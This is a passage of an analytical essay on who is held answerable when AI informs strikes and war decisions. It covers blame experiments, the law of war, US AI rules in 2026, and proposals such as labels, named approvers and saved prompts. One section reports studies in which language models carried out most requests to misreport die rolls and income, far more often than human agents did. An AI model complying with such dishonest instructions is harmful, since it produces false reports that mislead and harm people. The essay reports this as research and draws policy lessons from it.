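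The participants did not seem to expect the machine to protect them. When they could delegate to a machine, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent when they could delegate to a person, a difference that chance could explain. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Bad advice as an excuse

Leaders who rely on an intelligence assessment take advice but don't delegate the decision. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra studied advice-taking with a larger sample in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025). Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice urging one choice or the other, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4.

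A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had made the selfish choice without advice, 4.35 when a person had advised it, and 4.33 when the AI had advised it.

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. The sample was large enough to show that any difference between the two was probably no more than a third of a point. The judges held people somewhat more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a person, but did not punish them more for it.

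The judges spent 6.21 points punishing people who had ignored a person's advice to be generous and 6.03 points punishing those who had ignored the AI's. If these results carried over to war, a minister who attacked on a mistaken assessment would receive the same modest leniency whether an analyst or a model had written it. A minister who overruled a correct warning would be punished more than if he had never asked for advice.

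But the people in this experiment chose to be selfish, whereas those in the puzzle experiment failed at a task. Observers may be more willing to excuse an honest mistake. Most of the war cases fall in between, because a general who trusts a bad target list usually does not want to hit a school but may have been careless about checking.

### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to the machine

Delegating to a machine could make people behave worse even if it does not protect them from blame afterwards. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

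The first study had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report them. A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
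| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to see themselves, and be seen, as honest. Writing the rule "if the die shows one, report six" means explicitly telling the program to lie. Someone who instead turns the dial towards profit sets a goal without specifying how to reach it, so he can tell himself, or an investigator, that he never asked the program to lie.

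This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what people did, and they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. The 15 per cent figure probably also exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest 14 per cent of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in the numbers reported, which gives the result some support, although careless settings would raise those numbers too. The rules condition does not have this problem, and a quarter of participants in it still gave explicit instructions to lie, compared with one in twenty who lied when they reported the numbers themselves.

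Commanders also give orders of these kinds. An order to count police officers as militants is a rule, and whoever wrote it would have to defend it. The demand for more targets in Gaza was a goal. Lavender's cutoff worked much like the dial, because a commander could lower it without writing down which additional people the army might kill. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

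In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask the machine for more of it than the human. In a similar game about tax, participants told machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and told people to declare 85 per cent.

Human and machine agents differed far more in their compliance than in the instructions they received. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for complete cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while the models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an explicit ban at the end of the instructions greatly reduced their compliance. But an official who wants a distorted report can also choose between a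 person and a model, and a subordinate's reluctance may be the main obstacle to getting that report.

### What the operator feels

Experiments on the operator's sense of responsibility give mixed results. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to weigh enemy fighters against the risk to bystanders. Depending on the round, they had an aggressive AI adviser, a cautious one or none. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of control over their actions rose in the difficult rounds. An officer's account of his responsibility may therefore not match what he senses while acting.

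In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT if they spent extra time. Those who involved it gave the stranger significantly less, and people who thought the AI bore more responsibility used it more. But participants chose whether to involve it, so stingier people may simply have been more likely to do so.

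The Australian Army Research Centre describes the practical worry that soldiers who can blame a technological aid will take less care to prevent mistakes. The Australian experiments it recounts are somewhat reassuring, since AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Leib and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people felt the same shared responsibility whether a person or an AI had advised them. The officer who preferred Lavender to a grieving soldier's judgement might have found it just as easy to act on a list from a calm human analyst.

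### Whom the public blames after a strike

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a short story about a war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot is an experienced man in one version and an AI system that makes its own decisions in the other. Each participant read one version and rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

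The general received worse ratings when he had sent the machine. The table gives the size of each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary.

| Country | Increase in the general's responsibility | Decrease in the pilot's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 1.22 |

An increase of 0.7 means that about three-quarters of those who read about the machine rated the general above his average rating in the other version. The average rating for the pilot and general together hardly changed. Part of the responsibility Woods would have carried went to his commander and part to EMEX2, which courts cannot punish.

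Kneer and Christen later write that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved, but their own figures show the opposite for the general. Still, no human in the machine version, including the general, was blamed as heavily as Woods, the human pilot.

Delegating to a machine may protect operators from blame more than it protects generals. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with Americans about drone strikes that killed civilians by mistake. The more autonomy the drone had, the less people blamed its operator. This is the opposite of what Elish's moral crumple zone would predict, perhaps because survey respondents can learn how much control the operator had, while readers of early news reports about a disaster often can't.

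It is less clear how much people blame the makers. Kneer and Christen did not ask about the company that built EMEX2. Research on car crashes conflicts. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people put less responsibility on a self-driving car than on a human driver, and another in which they blamed the automation and its designers more. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) examined blame for AI systems, their developers and their users. Whether people blamed the AI itself depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all. These findings offer little evidence of how much people would blame a firm like Palantir, since its software suggests targets that an officer then approves.

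### Officials who follow an algorithm, or overrule it

Most military AI advises people rather than flying aircraft, so experiments on officials advised by AI may be a better guide than EMEX2. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, 1,098 Chinese citizens read about administrative errors. They blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error or helped to make it. Some may have hesitated to criticise their government in a survey, but that would have affected their answers about human errors too.

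American results are less favourable to officials. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a judge who releases a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In two samples totalling about 2,800 people, participants blamed the judge more for following an algorithm's advice than for deciding alone, by 9 points on a 100-point scale, and 6 points more than for deciding alone when the judge overruled an algorithm that had recommended prison. A third sample of about 1,400 people showed no significant difference in either case.

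The safest reading is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. People blamed the algorithm as well, but they did not blame him any less. Many thought he should have relied more on his own judgement, and one respondent explained that judges "hold the office". Human advice protected him no better, which agrees with Leib and colleagues' findings on punishment.

Blame varied with people's trust in experts. Compared with people who trusted experts least, those who trusted them most blamed the judge about a third more when he overruled the algorithm and about 17 per cent less when he followed it. An official whose supporters trust experts would therefore have some reason to follow an algorithm even when he doubts it, while one whose supporters distrust experts might lose little by ignoring it.

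Refusing to strike can bring blame. *Low-rank human-like agents* also describes an experiment in which a drone pilot had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for both. If officers expect to be blamed more for cancelling, they have a motive to approve a doubtful recommendation to strike even if they don't trust the machine.

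### From small sums to war

The rewards and fines in these experiments came to a few euros or pounds at most, and participants who rated a fictional general had nothing at stake. Such low stakes are less of a problem for comparisons than for absolute levels of blame or punishment. If people make the same allowance for bad advice from a person and from an AI when a charity loses £1.60, they may well treat the two alike when a school is hit, although the allowance could disappear. War also changes what people know, whom they support and who punishes, which is a larger problem for applying these results.

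Participants in these experiments learned who had decided, what the machine had advised and what followed. The public still does not know who approved the Minab strike. While such facts stay secret, a leader may not need to blame a machine. Secrecy could also make blaming a machine more effective than it was in the experiments, because outsiders could not check whether the software had made the recommendation.

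Blaming the machine might help a leader by making civilian deaths look accidental. According to Inkstick, a dissertation by a researcher named Roblin found in six survey experiments that support for using force was lower when civilian deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. Saying "the system made an error" suggests an accident, but an informed public might call the deaths at Minab foreseeable, given the known faults in the target database. The excuse could also backfire. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that unease about military AI centres on weapons that kill without human control. A leader who says the machine chose the target comes close to admitting to using such a weapon.

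General Smith also has no party, whereas in a real war many voters have made up their minds about the president before they hear his explanation. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel hypothesize that people prefer their own party's politicians to AI, but accept AI more readily when the other side is in power. If so, saying that a neutral system recommended an attack might reduce blame most among a president's opponents, while his supporters would not need persuading. This is a guess, since the hypothesis is about delegation rather than blame, and opponents could just as easily suspect that he had chosen the system.

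Rank probably matters most. In the puzzle experiment, the person who had lost money set the punishment, and in the study of advice, strangers who had nothing to fear set it. Soldiers are usually judged by their own superiors, who may have bought the software, written the procedures or approved the strike. The families in Minab have no say. Leib and colleagues cite a diary study in which people were less likely to confront wrongdoers who had more power than they did, and a president or defence secretary has more power than almost anyone who might confront them.

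None of these experiments asked serving officers to decide a colleague's punishment, so they provide almost no direct evidence about institutions. The nearest comparison is with courts. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers who were fined $1,000 to $15,000 after relying on AI-generated advice. But a lawyer signs a document, and an opponent with every reason to find mistakes reads it in a case overseen by an independent judge. An officer who approves a target from a classified list has no such opponent.

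## Rules and proposals for keeping a person answerable

A lawyer has a duty to check what he signs, so courts can fine him for relying on bad AI advice. Officers and governments have similar duties. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, and a state is responsible for what its forces do. But criminal law mostly punishes people who meant to do wrong, and the errors over Iraq, Minab and the Chinese ship seem to have been largely unintentional.

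American rules on AI could fill part of this gap, but in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the rule that dealt most directly with AI-written intelligence. The bills that might replace it were still before Congress that summer.

### What the law already requires

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do, whichever official made the error. It must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the damage. State responsibility is relatively easy to establish because nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, but the people who made the decision may face no consequences.

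A state might use force because someone trained its AI system badly, because an enemy poisoned the system's data, or because two countries' systems reacted to each other. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that such an attack is probably unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another legal excuse. The argument appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of policy recommendations from an Australian National University project. A cabinet that sincerely believed a model's mistaken forecast of an invasion would have made an honest mistake, but it would have trouble calling the mistake reasonable if nobody had compared the model's earlier forecasts with what happened.

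The main duty for a single strike comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this rule as binding customary law.

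How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can check very little, whereas planners can spend years checking a fixed building. Just Security therefore finds it hard to reconcile the Minab strike with the rule, and it considers the failure to verify the target to be a violation in itself, separate from hitting a school. The duty of care continues after approval, so investigators need to find out whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next.

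American procedure already includes a military lawyer in the targeting process. This would not have helped at Minab, because the lawyer would have reviewed the same outdated classification as everyone else.

### Why an honest mistake rarely leads to a trial

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. An officer who attacks a school believing it is a barracks does not intend to attack a civilian building. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an outdated database falls well short of the crime, provided nobody in the chain knew about the school.

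Command responsibility makes a military commander liable only for crimes that his subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, he is liable if he knew or should have known about those crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. (Just Security applies a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors.) If an analyst and the approving officer made an honest mistake, a general who ignored warnings about his database would not be liable under this rule, however careless he was, because his subordinates committed no crime.

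The UN mission's harsher view, that the United States acted recklessly at Minab, has some support in an earlier ruling. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough.

Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a building that turns out to be a school. The first makes an honest mistake because he relies on a file from last week, in which an analyst misread an image of the site. The second sees that his file is seven years old and knows that nobody has checked the site since, but he approves the strike anyway. The Yugoslav tribunal might have called him reckless, but the Rome Statute could still protect him because it requires intent and knowledge. The third never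 opens his file, so he can say he did not know how old the evidence was. This may make him harder to convict than the second, unless a court finds that he avoided the file on purpose.

The law therefore gives officers some reason not to check how old the evidence is. If the screen showed its age next to the approval button, they could no longer say they didn't know. That is a legal argument for the feature, in addition to the practical ones most people would give.

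According to Just Security, the most realistic charge in such cases is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the American military code. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the accused intended to hit a school. The prosecutor would still need a particular person to charge, and Thompson's problem of many hands makes that person hard to identify. Article 92 also applies only to people in uniform, so it doesn't cover a civilian analyst, a software company or the defence secretary.

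Leaders who start a war face even less risk of a trial. The International Criminal Court can try people for the crime of aggression, but it can try citizens of a non-member such as the United States only if the UN Security Council refers the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

### American rules in late 2026

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (White House, 2024) with a framework of detailed rules. The framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless readers were warned of this. It also required rigorous testing and trained human oversight of any AI used to estimate civilian casualties before a strike.

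On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in an order titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). The order does not name the framework, but the framework belonged to the memorandum, so the warning requirement has almost certainly been rescinded too. The order gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, but no such policy appears to be public.

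Opinions differ on how much the order loosened the rules. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* that the order pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026) sees a more careful administration in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, because the order requires testing and verification that Trump's earlier directives did not. Both can be right, since the order is stricter than Trump's 2025 policy and looser than Biden's on AI-written reports.

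The order also says that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable", but this refers only to the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. This provision does not make anyone answerable for a false report or for foreigners who die because of one, although other law may. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss an order that leaves accountability with the chain of command instead of outside regulators.

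The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapon systems with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary by the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Pentagon. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and since December 2025 the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days.

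This directive governs weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest or Maven when it recommends a building as a target. When an officer chooses the coordinates for a missile, the strike involves human judgement, but the directive sets no standard for the intelligence behind that choice.

Trump's order also told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter about the risks of a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or limited human judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no new version seems to be public.

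Congress has mostly told agencies to measure their AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the yearly defence act, requires the head of every intelligence agency to "track and evaluate" how well its AI performs, including on accountability, but does not require anyone to publish the results. The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a model used only to help a dozen officials decide whether to attack Iran would not count.

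The bills for 2027 are more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would require records of how systems select targets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes labels for AI output that informs lethal targeting. The bill would also put the existing analytic standards into law, so a director could no longer weaken them without Congress.

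| Rule | Main requirement | Status | Does it cover analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of October 2024 | Warning on reports based solely on AI | Rescinded, June 2026 | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force | In force; rewrite ordered | No |
| Defence act for 2026 | Agencies track their AI's performance | Law since December 2025 | Yes |
| Senate intelligence bill for 2027 | Labels on AI output for lethal targeting | Proposed, August 2026 | Yes |
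| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Records of target selection | Proposed, June 2026 | Only for targeting |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Procedures to identify the responsible commander | Proposed, June 2026 | Only for the use of force |

International texts apply to more kinds of AI but are not binding. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty countries have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. Its recommended measures include training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, which collected governments' views, also raised the problem of automation bias. Training is sensible, but the West Point experiment gives little reason to rely on it alone, since participants who knew more about AI were no less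 likely to follow its wrong advice.

### Proposals for decisions to go to war

The Australian project brought together lawyers, engineers, political scientists and others between 2022 and 2025, with money from Australia's defence department. They published their research in an Australian journal and in the *Cambridge Forum on AI*, and discussed their recommendations with Australian officials.

Erskine, who led the project, describes two ways in which decision-support systems could make war seem more acceptable. Leaders may imagine that the system has taken over some of their responsibility, and they may treat its output as settling a question that is still open. A cabinet that wants to act in self-defence has to decide whether an attack is really coming, whether anything short of force would stop it and how much harm to accept. The cabinet may stop discussing these questions once a screen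 shows "80 per cent", even though that figure could settle only the first, if any.

She proposes teaching leaders that the outputs are "data-driven guesses", designing systems so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents, and stating explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies. She also wants new international norms on when leaders may use such systems at all. The explicit statement would be easy to adopt but would probably achieve the least, since Bush and Blair both accepted responsibility over Iraq and stayed in office.

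Erskine also argues that institutions can be responsible as well as individuals. A state or defence department can gather information, deliberate and act through its own procedures, and it outlasts its officials. In her view, it can therefore have duties and deserve blame, whereas AI systems lack the understanding and self-reflection that responsibility requires.

This argument fits Minab, where many people let the target database go out of date over many years. The objection is that blaming an institution can excuse everyone in it, as it largely did after 11 September and the invasion of Iraq. But both the institution and individuals can be held responsible if the institution's duties pass to whoever runs it. A defence secretary who inherits an outdated list of protected sites still decides whether the office that updates it keeps its staff.

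Other contributors make more practical proposals. Jenny Davis wants senior officers and intelligence specialists, not technicians, to make the decisions that AI informs. Neil Renic recommends leaving some slack in the process, and using virtual-reality exercises to find the speed at which people can no longer reason about a decision or override the machine. Sarah Logan, who studied language models in intelligence, points out that agencies can't easily inspect the training data of models they buy, and that most of it is in English. She proposes common purchasing rules and a place to test tools before agencies rely on them.

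Deeks advises governments not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's. This is a good rule for identifying aircraft but much harder to apply to forecasts of war, because a state that faced two serious crises a year would need fifty years to collect a hundred results to compare their accuracy.

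### Labels

The 2024 warning rule was still formally in force in the spring of 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated without a warning. But the agency could have argued that the rule, like the geospatial agency's label, did not apply, because an analyst had contributed to the report, so it was not based "solely" on AI.

The Senate's intelligence bill would order a review of labels for information that AI has "generated or modified". This wording would have covered the ship report, but it could cover almost everything else once software transcribes, translates or edits most of an agency's work. If 950 of 1,000 reports carry the label, a commander can't give them all extra scrutiny and will probably stop noticing the label.

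A more useful label would describe the human work, such as "AI chose 60 sources and wrote the draft. The analyst read 12 of them." The commander would then know how much to check, and the analyst would have a reason to read more than 12. An agency may prefer the general warning because it lets the agency say afterwards that the commander should have been careful.

### A named approver

The public still does not know who approved the Minab strike. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the House defence bill would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force with AI-enabled systems. Identifying the responsible officer lets investigators question him and gives him a reason to ask questions before he approves anything.

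Requiring a person to approve each target does not ensure a careful check. People approved every target in Gaza, reportedly after about 20 seconds for many of them. At half an hour per check, reviewing a thousand targets in one eight-hour day would take 63 officers. If an army assigned them all to one officer, he would be blamed for mistakes he had no time to catch, which fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone almost exactly.

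People should sign for what they control. The approving officer could sign to confirm that they looked at a recent image of the target building. A more senior commander would sign for the number of targets each officer must review, the maximum age of the evidence and, with a system like Lavender, the cutoff score.

It is often unclear what a leader had read before taking a country to war, even though it is clear who made the decision. Before an attack, a president could sign a short statement naming the assessment he relied on, its stated probability and any dissent. Such a statement in early 2003 would have made it harder to present Iraq's aluminium tubes as undisputed evidence of a nuclear programme. A president might come to sign these statements without reading what an aide had drafted, but he would still be answerable for what they said.

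### Saved inputs and prompts

Much of what is known about the hamlet ratings survives because lawyers in an unrelated case wanted the tapes. The Senate defence bill would require such records for the systems it covers, including the "data and logic" of target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Liang reports. The House has its own programme for reporting AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*. Near misses, such as the one involving the Chinese ship, are especially valuable because nobody has died and people may be more willing to explain what they did.

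For an assessment by a language model, a useful record would contain:

- the documents that the model received, as they stood that day
- every prompt and every draft, including the drafts that nobody used
- the model's version and settings
- each change that a person made afterwards, with a name and a time.

The unused drafts would expose an official who ran the model thirty times and kept the answer he wanted. Investigators also need to know which version of the model was used so that they can run it again. Suppliers frequently update and withdraw models, so an agency would have to make them keep a copy. Trump's order helps a little by directing agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Deeks goes further by proposing contracts that let the government examine a system's data, training and limitations.

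Outsiders also need to know that nobody altered the record later. A standard method is to run the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes if even a comma in the file changes. The agency could give the code to a congressional committee on the day of the decision without revealing the contents. If the file that investigators receive years later produces the same code, it is the original.

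A complete, unaltered record does little to keep anyone answerable if the people it might embarrass decide who reads it, as the Pentagon does with the Minab files. An inspector general could hold a copy. Analysts would also need legal protection against anyone searching the record for signs of political disloyalty.

### Mandatory dissent

The State Department's analysts dissented before the Iraq war, as did Israel's devil's advocate office before 7 October, but leaders were free to ignore them. A stronger rule would require the official who relies on an assessment to answer the main objection in writing before using force. Under that rule, Israeli commanders would have had to explain why the devil's advocate was wrong, and some might have been unable to.

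Software could write the objection when no analyst is willing to. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also contributed to the Australian project, think AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They explored the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and the Able Archer exercise of 1983. A standing instruction to explain the evidence on the assumption that Soviet fear was real would have put that explanation into the American estimates of 1984. Wheeler and Holmes warn that relying too much on AI could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

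A compulsory dissent easily becomes boilerplate, especially when a model can write one in seconds. An agency could detect this by recording what each dissent changed. If 200 in a row led to no new wording, no lower confidence and no request for more intelligence, either the assessments were excellent or nobody was reading the dissents. Comparing the assessments with later events would help show which. Limiting the rule to decisions about using force would also keep dissents few enough for people to take them seriously.

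### Independent inquiry with power to publish

States already have a duty under customary law to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and the Pentagon's manual repeats it. Just Security argues that the law also requires a public and independent investigation of Minab. That would be desirable, but the rules it cites require an investigation and do not clearly require anyone to publish the result.

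An effective inquiry would have the power to summon witnesses, obtain the original records, examine political leaders as well as their advisers, and decide for itself when to publish. Bush's commission on Iraq could not examine how politicians had used the intelligence. The American report on the 1983 war scare stayed secret for 25 years. Central Command has been reviewing the findings about its own officers at Minab.

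Deeks recommends open reviews after any AI error in the field, modelled on those that armies hold when they kill civilians. The United States would first have to rebuild its capacity for such reviews, because the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who worked on civilian harm. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two engineers in the Australian project, suggest an independent regulator, with nuclear safety as a starting point. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has already reported on how the country's agencies use AI, without a disaster to prompt it.

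Governments have legitimate secrets, such as the identity of a source, and an inquiry that could publish anything would soon lose access to them. A judge could settle disputes over what to black out. Finding out what went wrong can also conflict with punishing people for it. Air accident investigators often get frank answers because their reports do not assign blame. A similar inquiry might be the fastest way to learn why Central Command's staff expected Maven to warn them, but the families in Minab would still need a separate process that could hold someone to account.

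A government can weaken an inquiry without limiting its formal powers, by choosing friendly members or starting it late. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry published severe criticism of Blair in 2016, nine years after Blair left office.
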